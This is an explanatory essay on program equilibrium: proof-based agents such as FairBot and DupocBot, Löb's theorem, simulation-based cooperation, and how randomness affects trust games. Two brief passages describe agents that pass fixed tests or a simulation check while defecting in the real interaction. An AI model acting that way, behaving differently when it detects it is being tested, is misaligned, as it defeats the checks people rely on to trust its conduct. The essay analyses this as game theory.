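Even if both sides could match their code perfectly, they would still have to choose what to write in it. Suppose the bakery and the café can demand any whole number of cents from $0 to $10. Each firm's minimax payoff is $0, because the other can demand the full $10. By the folk theorem, each of the 1,001 ways to divide the $10 is then the result of some program equilibrium, including $10 for the bakery and nothing for the café. If the café has a standing offer worth $2, its minimax payoff rises to $2, but 801 splits remain.

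For example, both firms could submit the same program, which demands $7 for the bakery and $3 for the café if the codes match, and $10 otherwise. If the café instead submits a program that demands $4, the bakery's program demands $10 and the café gets nothing. Swapping the $7 and the $3 gives an equally stable agreement.

The firms would face this problem even without visible code, because the 1,001 splits are already equilibria when each firm just names its demand. A café that expects the bakery to ask for $7 can do no better than ask for $3. In this game, visible code makes the choice harder by adding wasteful agreements. For example, both firms could submit a program that demands $3 for each of them and leaves $4 unclaimed. Without visible code, either firm would raise its demand to $7, but here that means changing its program, and the other firm's program responds to the change by demanding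 $10. Any two demands that add up to $10 or less can be stable in this way, which makes 501,501 possible deals instead of 1,001.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these splits, not even an even split over a wasteful one. The two firms also have to pick the same split. If the bakery submits the $7–$3 program and the café submits a program for an even split, the codes differ, so both programs demand $10 and there is no deal.

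Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, in which a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two doing so without speaking to each other, but think it fairly likely after a conversation, even a non-binding one. That conversation is an ordinary negotiation. The code can guarantee that both sides keep to the result, but the result depends on how they bargain beforehand, which is the subject of the informal models of dividing a surplus. For example, if the café's agent becomes convinced that the bakery will submit only the $7–$3 program, its best reply is to submit the same program and take the $3.

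## Theorems about agents that prove what the other will do

An agent that compares code rejects any program that differs from its own by a single space, even if the two would behave identically. It would do better to check what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that does this with mathematical proofs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

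FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

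The outcome is harder to work out when two FairBots play each other, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit this rule. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that the two FairBots cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves the statement φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem is:

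if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true" (□φ → φ) only when it can prove φ itself. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, □φ → φ amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof that both are true has five steps:

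1. The two programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A. If A has a proof, for instance, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. PA can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ (A and B).

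Both FairBots eventually find this proof and cooperate. Neither has to wait for the other, because the proof exists whether or not anybody has looked for it.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then φ." In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ).

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together give φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □Ψ → □φ.
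2. By assumption PA ⊢ □φ → φ, so PA ⊢ □Ψ → φ.
3. But □Ψ → φ is exactly what Ψ means, so PA ⊢ Ψ.
4. Ψ now has a proof, so PA ⊢ □Ψ, and step 2 gives PA ⊢ φ.

The argument that two FairBots will cooperate does not depend on their having identical source code. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and in many cases so do FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems.

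This also solves the extra-comment problem in the flour deal. Suppose each firm's program demands $5 if it can prove that the other will demand at most $5, and demands $10 otherwise. By the same five steps, both demand $5, however their programmers wrote the code. But the firms still have to aim for the same split, as they do with programs that compare code. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems but don't resolve those problems.

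### PrudentBot

FairBot scores 3 against CooperateBot, although it could safely score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

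The second test needs a slightly stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. Proving that FairBot's search fails therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

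Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that always cooperates, though it may seem unfair. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated into something nastier but didn't, so on paper the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

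PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party, because a program that considers only how the opponent treats it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

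### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may search forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies a version that always finishes. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches the same proofs for one showing that its opponent defects, and cooperates unless it finds one.

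The limit on proof length can decide the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof about DefectBot fits in ten characters. CupodBot(1,000,000,000) allows proofs of about 200,000 pages, so it easily finds a proof that DefectBot defects, and it defects too.

Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016) introduced. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of length at most k". If the system proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k above some number, then φ[k] has a proof of length at most k for every large enough k. Here φ[k] is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of this statement of length at most k, so the theorem's condition is met and such a proof exists for large k.

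Critch and colleagues presented this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in several talks. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the two programs would defect. They usually reasoned that DupocBot would have to prove that DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do. The actual proof avoids this regress with a sentence that refers to itself, like Ψ above.

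The same theorem implies that two CupodBots both defect. This is surprising too, because CupodBot seems nicer. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. But DupocBot cooperates if it proves that its copy will cooperate, and CupodBot defects if it proves that its copy will defect, so each program's prediction about its copy is self-fulfilling.

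Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the same reasoning. Two organisations would each adopt a policy of cooperating once sure that the other will, and let the other inspect their rules and staff. Both would sign a statement that they are going to cooperate. Their policies would make the statement true, even though it would not be a contract.

Stevens (2016) warned that applying the bounded theorem might be less straightforward than Critch's paper suggested. In July 2026, as Levine reports, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version for a fully specified proof system and checked the proof by computer. Nobody has worked out how large k has to be, which Levine lists as an open problem.

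### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program's rule is the other's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but this symmetry doesn't prove that their moves are opposite. Exchanging the two words in a program's code doesn't exchange them inside the proof system, so a proof might be longer than its mirror image.

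Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by building a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It consists of PA, two symbols that stand for cooperating and defecting, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this exchange transposition, and it settles the match:

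1. Suppose DupocBot(k) plays a and CupodBot(k) plays b.
2. Transposition turns each program into the other and reverses both moves. CupodBot therefore plays the opposite of a, and DupocBot plays the opposite of b.
3. CupodBot plays b, so b is the opposite of a. Exactly one of them cooperates.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, in their proof system. With the payoffs used so far, the main results for large k are as follows. Each cell gives the row program's payoff, then the column program's:

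| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Two DupocBots form a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them can't score 5, because the remaining DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

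### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. An earlier version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs.

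Machine checking is useful here because experts' intuitions are unreliable too. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, once its limit on proof length, k, is large enough. A short proof that DIMCID defects would show that "I cooperate" is false, which makes "if I cooperate, you defect" automatically true. DIMCID would then find a proof of that statement and defect. Because a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, the bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that it does defect. This also answers one of Critch and colleagues' open problems by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other.

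Some matches remain undecided because it can be hard to prove that a search fails. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, making the proof wrong. So it finds none and defects, which means that the statement "this program defects against its copy" is true but has no proof within the limit.

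The difficulty affects PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limit on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses the same limit, k, for both of its tests. Whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the open question of whether the system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. If such proofs are too long, PrudentBot defects in both matches. The natural remedy is to raise the limit for the test involving DefectBot, since the system can always prove that a particular search fails if the proof is allowed to be long enough.

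Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings of their twelve main programs and reduced the other nine to questions of this kind. One of the nine pairs CupodBot with a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate". This pairing is another of Critch and colleagues' open problems.

### When the code is only partly visible

All of these results assume that each program reads the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also define a weaker condition, partial transparency, in which a program instead receives a belief, which is a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but several programs may produce the same one. If every program produces the same belief, it reveals nothing about the opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game.

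Their main theorem about partial transparency applies when both players can secretly change their programs. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any move, the player could submit a different program that looks the same to the other side and makes that move. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks its program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

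To prove this, suppose one player's move isn't a best response to the other's. That player can switch to a program that looks the same to the other program but makes a better move. The other program receives the same belief as before, so its move doesn't change, and the player who switched gains. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

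Suppose the bakery can test the café's agent on a fixed set of cases but can't read its code. The café can then submit an agent that gives agreeable answers to the tests and acts however the café wants in the actual deal, as long as the deal isn't one of the test cases. So the bakery learns nothing it can use to enforce an agreement.

Hidden changes have some benefit in the flour deal because they rule out wasteful agreements. For example, the firms can't agree to demand $3 each, because the café would secretly demand $7 instead. All 1,001 ways to divide the whole $10 remain possible, as does the outcome in which both firms demand $10 and get nothing.

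A program can also act on partial evidence about the other program's code. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot to cooperate if, among the programs it might be facing, those it can prove will cooperate have a high enough total probability. This version can cooperate with a defector if its beliefs are misleading. In the paper's simulated populations, more transparency generally led to more cooperation.

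### Neural networks, unfamiliar code and dice

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need computations too long to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues describe their own programs as toys compared with large neural networks. They hope that methods for interpreting a network's internal computations will help narrow the gap between the two, but nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do in a negotiation.

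A firm might get around this by submitting a short program that demands $5 if it proves that the other side will demand at most $5, and otherwise lets the network decide. The argument from Löb's theorem uses only what a program does when it finds a proof, which doesn't involve the network, so two such programs would still agree on an even split. But deterrence would then depend on the network, because the other firm could gain by submitting a greedier program if the network tended to give in when no proof was found.

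The search is also slow, because checking every string of up to k characters takes time that grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs would do instead of running them. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works well when the programs' authors expected each other, but less well when they didn't. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility.

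Even a fast proof search can fail on unfamiliar code. Two programs may behave identically, yet one may be so tangled that no proof about it fits within the limit. DupocBot then defects against a program that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues regard this as partly a virtue, since it rewards people for writing programs that others can understand. However, it could also prevent two firms from making a deal they both want. Levine suggests that an agent without a proof could use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or disproved them.

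An opponent can prove what a program will do if the program's random numbers come from a visible seed, but can prove only the probabilities if they are truly random. Suppose a program uses quantum randomness to cooperate with probability 99%. DupocBot cannot prove that the program will cooperate, so DupocBot defects and gets an average payoff of 4.96, while the program gets 0.01.

Critch and colleagues avoid this with a version of DupocBot that reasons about probabilities. If it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q. Löb's argument still works, and for large k two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or exactly q² if their dice are independent. With independent dice and the usual payoffs, each averages

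3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q²,

which is 2.89 for q = 0.9, compared with 3 for certain cooperation. A player who cooperated less than 90% of the time would average at most 1, because the other program would find no proof and always defect. The proof covers only the odds, though. In 9% of games, a given player cooperates while the other defects, and nobody can tell in advance which games those will be.

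## Theorems about agents that simulate each other

The most direct way to find out what another program will do is to run it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could run its opponent, giving it the program's own code as input, and copy the resulting move. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot. But two copies of the program would keep running each other forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke this circle with dice. His program, the epsilon-grounded FairBot, has two instructions:

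1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and make the same move.

When two of these grounded FairBots meet, each run in the chain has a probability ε of being the last. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. It takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε = 1%. The last run produces cooperation and each run above it copies that move, so the two programs cooperate however long the chain is.

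Grounded FairBots use randomness only to end a circular calculation. It doesn't hide their moves, as it would to protect a player in rock-paper-scissors, because two grounded FairBots cooperate whatever the random draws are. Each run needs a fresh draw. If every run restarted a pseudorandom generator from the same seed, every run would get the same result, and the chain of simulations would stop at once or never.

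### What a defector can gain

Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability q when it faces a grounded FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q. The simulated opponent and the real one roll separate dice, so the two players' moves are independent, and with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the opponent averages

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

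As a function of q, this curve bends downwards, so q = 1 is the best choice exactly when the curve is not already falling there. Its slope is 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)q, which equals 1 − 3ε at q = 1. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply exactly when ε is at most 1/3. (With Oesterheld's own payoffs, where T is 4, the limit is 2/3.)

Checking only the two pure moves would give the wrong limit on ε. Always defecting earns 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 earned by always cooperating until ε reaches 1/2. But at ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates with probability 5/6 averages about 3.02.

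A larger ε shortens the chain but lets defectors gain more. At ε = 1/3, the chain lasts three runs on average, and DefectBot's average payoff is 2.33 against the grounded FairBot's 0.67. At ε = 1%, their average payoffs are 1.04 and 0.99.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it too loses a little at the start against a player that always defects. The same construction turns any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for a game played once, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

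### What simulation gains over proof, and what it costs

DupocBot defects against a program that uses quantum randomness to cooperate 99% of the time. A grounded FairBot with ε = 1% cooperates with the same program 99.01% of the time, and both receive an average payoff of about 2.99.

Simulation also treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if their code differs. Cooper and colleagues point out that it works on programs nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks. A bakery that can prove nothing about the café's network can still run it. The bakery may not even need to read the code. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan that some papers study games in which players can run each other's programs but not look inside them.

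This works only if the simulated agent can't tell that it is in a simulation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a test that doesn't meet this condition. To avoid long chains, the testing program runs the opponent once, against CooperateBot, and cooperates if the opponent cooperated there. An opponent can beat this test by first running whatever program it faces on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, while the testing program crashes because it has nothing to run. The opponent can therefore cooperate in the test and defect in the game. A grounded FairBot runs the opponent against the grounded FairBot itself, so in a program game the simulation and the real game look the same. An agent in the real world might find other clues, such as the time of day.

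The main drawback is running time. Filan complained that the chain seems wasteful because a smaller ε means more runs that all end in the same move, while the proof that two FairBots cooperate takes a fixed time to find. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the runs. This shortcut helps when the opponent's code is simple, which is also when proof works best. Time limits can also prevent cooperation. The same forum post describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer. It can time out against a grounded FairBot and defect, although it would have cooperated with a little more time.

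Like the proof-based FairBot, a grounded FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad this is. A player might choose at random from a ladder of programs, in which the lowest always cooperates and each of the others cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one below it. The second-lowest program would then defect against any program that exploits the lowest. But Oesterheld also guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in a real tournament would not work, and to win, a program should exploit those. Telling the two cases apart is difficult, because a program would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, and it is unclear how to simulate "this program, except that it defects".

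### When a simulator meets a prover

Two firms might well choose different methods, one submitting a grounded FairBot and the other submitting DupocBot, a program that searches for proofs. Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that the two programs would still cooperate.

1. If B has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
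3. Together these give □B → B, so by Löb's theorem B has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument assumes an unlimited proof search, as in the original FairBot. The argument is even simpler for the program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate", because that statement follows directly from the grounded FairBot's two instructions.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but a grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the requirement to a proof that the opponent does so with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. Otherwise, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

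All these pairs are program equilibria if ε is small enough that cooperation is the best reply. CliqueBot remains the exception, because it defects against the grounded FairBot, which nearly always copies that defection.

### Three players and a cascade of simulations

With three players, a natural approach is for each program to simulate both of the others. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of runs at depth d is (2(1 − ε))ᵈ. With ε = 1%, that is about 926 runs at depth ten.

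Cooper and colleagues show that such a cascade may never end. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it cooperates outright, or if both of the runs it starts finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is the probability that the programs reach a decision. With ε = 1%, they reach one only about 1% of the time.

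One way around this is to simulate a single opponent, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator adds 1 to everybody's payoff and each defector keeps 2, copying a random opponent supports full cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This method fails when the punisher has to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, two players can each add 3 to everybody's payoff or take 8 for themselves, and the third player, a kind of judge, can only move 3 units from one of them to the other. If the judge simulates one player and sees a defection, that player may have been punishing the other.

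### Simulation with shared dice

Cooper and colleagues stop the cascade by controlling the dice that simulated programs receive. With shared dice, every program receives the same long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, make an opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the list with its first T numbers removed, then with the first T − 1 removed, and so on until only the first is missing.
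4. Treat the results as the history of T rounds and choose a move for the next round.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Then T is 2. With two numbers removed, the list begins with 0.04, so every simulated program makes its opening move, which gives round one. With one number removed, the programs respond to round one and produce round two. With the full list, they produce round three, which is the real move. Every simulation stops at the same 0.04, so the cascade can't grow forever. Many runs are duplicates, and a program has to store their results to keep its average running time finite.

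A program that receives a list can determine which round it is in, but not whether that round is real or part of a simulation of a later round. Defecting in any round therefore risks punishment in later rounds, as it would in a game that is actually repeated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves a similar equivalence for players who share a device that simulates their whole interaction, including their use of the device.

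With shared dice, simulating programs can reach any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than its minimax payoff. These include everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, except outcomes where a player gets exactly its minimax payoff, and add outcomes that need a joint coin toss. For instance, the trend setter and the copier could reach 5 each, while independent dice gave them at most 3⅛. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* acknowledges that some of the new equilibria are worse than those of the original game, but predicts that players would adopt joint simulation only if they each expected to gain from it.

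The scheme requires a lot of coordination. The players need the same list, and getting one is a separate problem for agents that distrust each other. They also need the same ε. If their values differ slightly, the programs still halt but no longer correspond to a repeated game. Finally, the players may have to punish anyone who uses private randomness. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who picks one of 20 targets at random and can be stopped only by guarding that target. If the thief uses private randomness, a simulation may pick a different target from the one the thief robs.

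### Simulation with private dice

Without a shared list, each program can run the same procedure with its own private list. Each program's simulated history is then internally consistent but differs from the others'. One player may simulate a history in which Alice cheats and everyone punishes her, while another simulates one in which everyone cooperates. The first player then punishes Alice, but the second does not.

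This limits how reliably the others can catch a cheat. Suppose Alice defects with probability q. Simulating many rounds need not help the others catch her, because she can base her decision on the number that comes just after the first one below ε. That number is the same in every round of a given simulated history, so a simulator sees her defect in all the rounds or in none. The others each catch her with probability at most q, independently of one another and of whether she really defects.

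Cooper and colleagues show that, apart from borderline cases, programs of this kind can sustain an agreement with private dice exactly when no player can gain by departing from it with some probability q, given that each of the others independently switches to punishment with probability q. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, because a player who defects with probability q averages 3 − q − q², which is less than the 3 from always cooperating. Private dice are also enough in any game where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's move. The game with the judge is one of these, and full cooperation is stable there if ε is below 1/6.

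A small trust game fails the test. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Sending and returning gives them $4 and $2, more than their minimax payoffs of $3 and $0, so Tennenholtz's programs can enforce it. But if player 2 is greedy with probability q and player 1 keeps the money with probability q, player 2 averages

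(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²,

which is $2.25 at q = 1/4. Player 2 therefore gains by cheating a quarter of the time.

A different pair of programs solves this particular game. Player 2's program always returns the $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice, with independent randomness, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. If player 2 instead submitted a program that kept the $4 with probability q, player 2 would average (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than $2. Player 1's program can run two simulations without starting a cascade of simulations because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

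### Three pirates

No such trick works in Cooper and colleagues' pirate game. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If only one hires a lawyer, the lawyer costs him one piece if the others cooperate and is useless if anyone defects. If two or more hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the remaining pirate does.

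The other two pirates can thus hold any defector to 9, but only if they both hire lawyers. With shared dice they catch a defector together, so cooperation for 10 each is stable. Now suppose they have private dice, and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. If each of the others hires a lawyer with probability 3/4, both do so 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75.

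If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Either way, cheating pays.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs can't sustain full cooperation here with private dice if they learn about each other only by simulation and don't use endless computation as a threat. A program's depth, the number of levels of simulation it goes through, varies with its dice.

1. Take the greatest depth t that pirate 1's program reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and let pirate 1 defect whenever it gets that deep.
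2. Another program can notice this only at depth t + 1 or more. Defecting in response is no use, because pirate 1 would still average at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. So the others must hire lawyers, and for that to be a sufficient deterrent, pirate 2's program has to reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time.
3. Then pirate 2 could defect at depth t + 1 or more. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, but t was the greatest depth that it reaches so often.

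Researchers still don't know exactly which payoffs programs can reach by simulating each other with private randomness, even for two players. Programs that compare code can enforce the pirates' agreement without randomness, because both punishers read the same altered code and so always agree on whether somebody has broken the deal.

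## Theorems about predicting an agent that has its own dice

The pirates' programs can simulate each other for free, as often as they like. But analysing a complicated agent takes time and money, and often only one side has the access to do it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore studied games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to learn what the other player's agent will do. They assumed that the prediction includes the result of any dice the agent rolls. In a 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues gave the agent dice that nobody can predict, and much of the benefit of simulation disappeared.

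Their main example is a trust game. Bob's robot, which could be just a piece of software, offers Alice an investment. If she lends it $100,000, it can earn a profit of $40,000 and split this evenly with her, or it can steal her money. She can also walk out. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
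| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't find out anything about the robot, Bob does best with one that defects. It earns him $100,000 instead of $20,000 if she trusts it, and makes no difference if she walks out. Alice therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

### When Alice can predict the exact move

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 for pure-strategy simulation, which tells her exactly what Bob's robot will do. Suppose also that the robot can't react to being simulated. Ideally, Bob would submit a cooperative robot and Alice would check it, earning her $18,000 and Bob $20,000. But if the robot is sure to cooperate, Alice can save $2,000 by trusting it without checking. And if she never checks, Bob is better off with a robot that defects.

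In the equilibrium that the 2023 paper's method gives for this game, both players mix. If Bob submits a defecting robot with probability d, trusting blindly earns Alice an average of

20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d.

If she simulates, she trusts the cooperative robots and walks out on the others, for an average of

20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d.

The two are equal when d is 2%. Bob earns $20,000 from a cooperative robot whether or not Alice checks, and $100,000 from a defecting robot if she doesn't check, so he is indifferent between the two robots when she checks 80% of the time. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob averages $20,000, so both are much better off than if she walked out.

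Bob must still defect sometimes, because Alice would not pay to simulate him if she were sure he would cooperate. When he defects 2% of the time, simulating him saves her from a $100,000 loss one time in 50, so on average it saves exactly the $2,000 it costs. If the cost fell to $1,000, Bob would defect 1% of the time, and Alice would still simulate him 80% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a limited number of threshold costs, a small change in the cost changes how often the simulated player deviates but not how often the other player simulates.

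Their main positive result concerns what they call generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if Bob could publicly commit to a single move in advance. Leaving aside games with certain ties in the payoffs, they prove that in every such game, pure-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulation is cheap enough. The old equilibrium can also survive. In the example, if Alice expects the robot to defect at least 90% of the time, checking is worth no more to her than the $2,000 it costs, so she walks out without checking.

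### How unpredictable dice destroy the deal

Now suppose the robot has quantum dice. Alice's $2,000 then buys only mixed-strategy simulation, which tells her the probability r that the robot will cooperate. If she trusts it, her average payoff is

20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100,

and Bob's is

20r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 80r.

Bob's payoff rises as r falls, so he wants the least cooperative robot that Alice will still trust. The deal falls apart in these steps:

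1. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. If he lowers its cooperation rate to 99%, an Alice who simulates it will still trust it, because trusting earns her an average of $18,800 and walking out earns nothing. Bob's average rises from $20,000 to $20,800.
2. The same reasoning takes him down to 102/120, or 85%. Trusting the robot then earns Alice $2,000 on average, which just covers the cost of the simulation.
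3. He can go lower still. By the time Alice sees the result, she has already spent the $2,000, so she only compares trusting with walking out. She is willing to trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or 83.3%. At that rate, Bob averages $33,300 and Alice averages nothing.
4. Alice can work all this out in advance. If she simulates, she pays $2,000 to find a robot that is worth nothing to her, so she doesn't simulate.
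5. If Alice never simulates, Bob's best robot always defects, so she walks out.

Bob can't restore the deal by choosing at random among several robots. Whenever there is some chance that Alice will trust him, a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time earns him less than the 83.3% robot. Alice walks out on any robot below 83.3% if she simulates it, so among those he would use only the one that always defects. She gains nothing from simulating either of the two robots that are left. (The argument assumes that Alice trusts the robot when she is indifferent. If she didn't, Bob could raise the rate to 83.4%, which would leave her an average of $80.)

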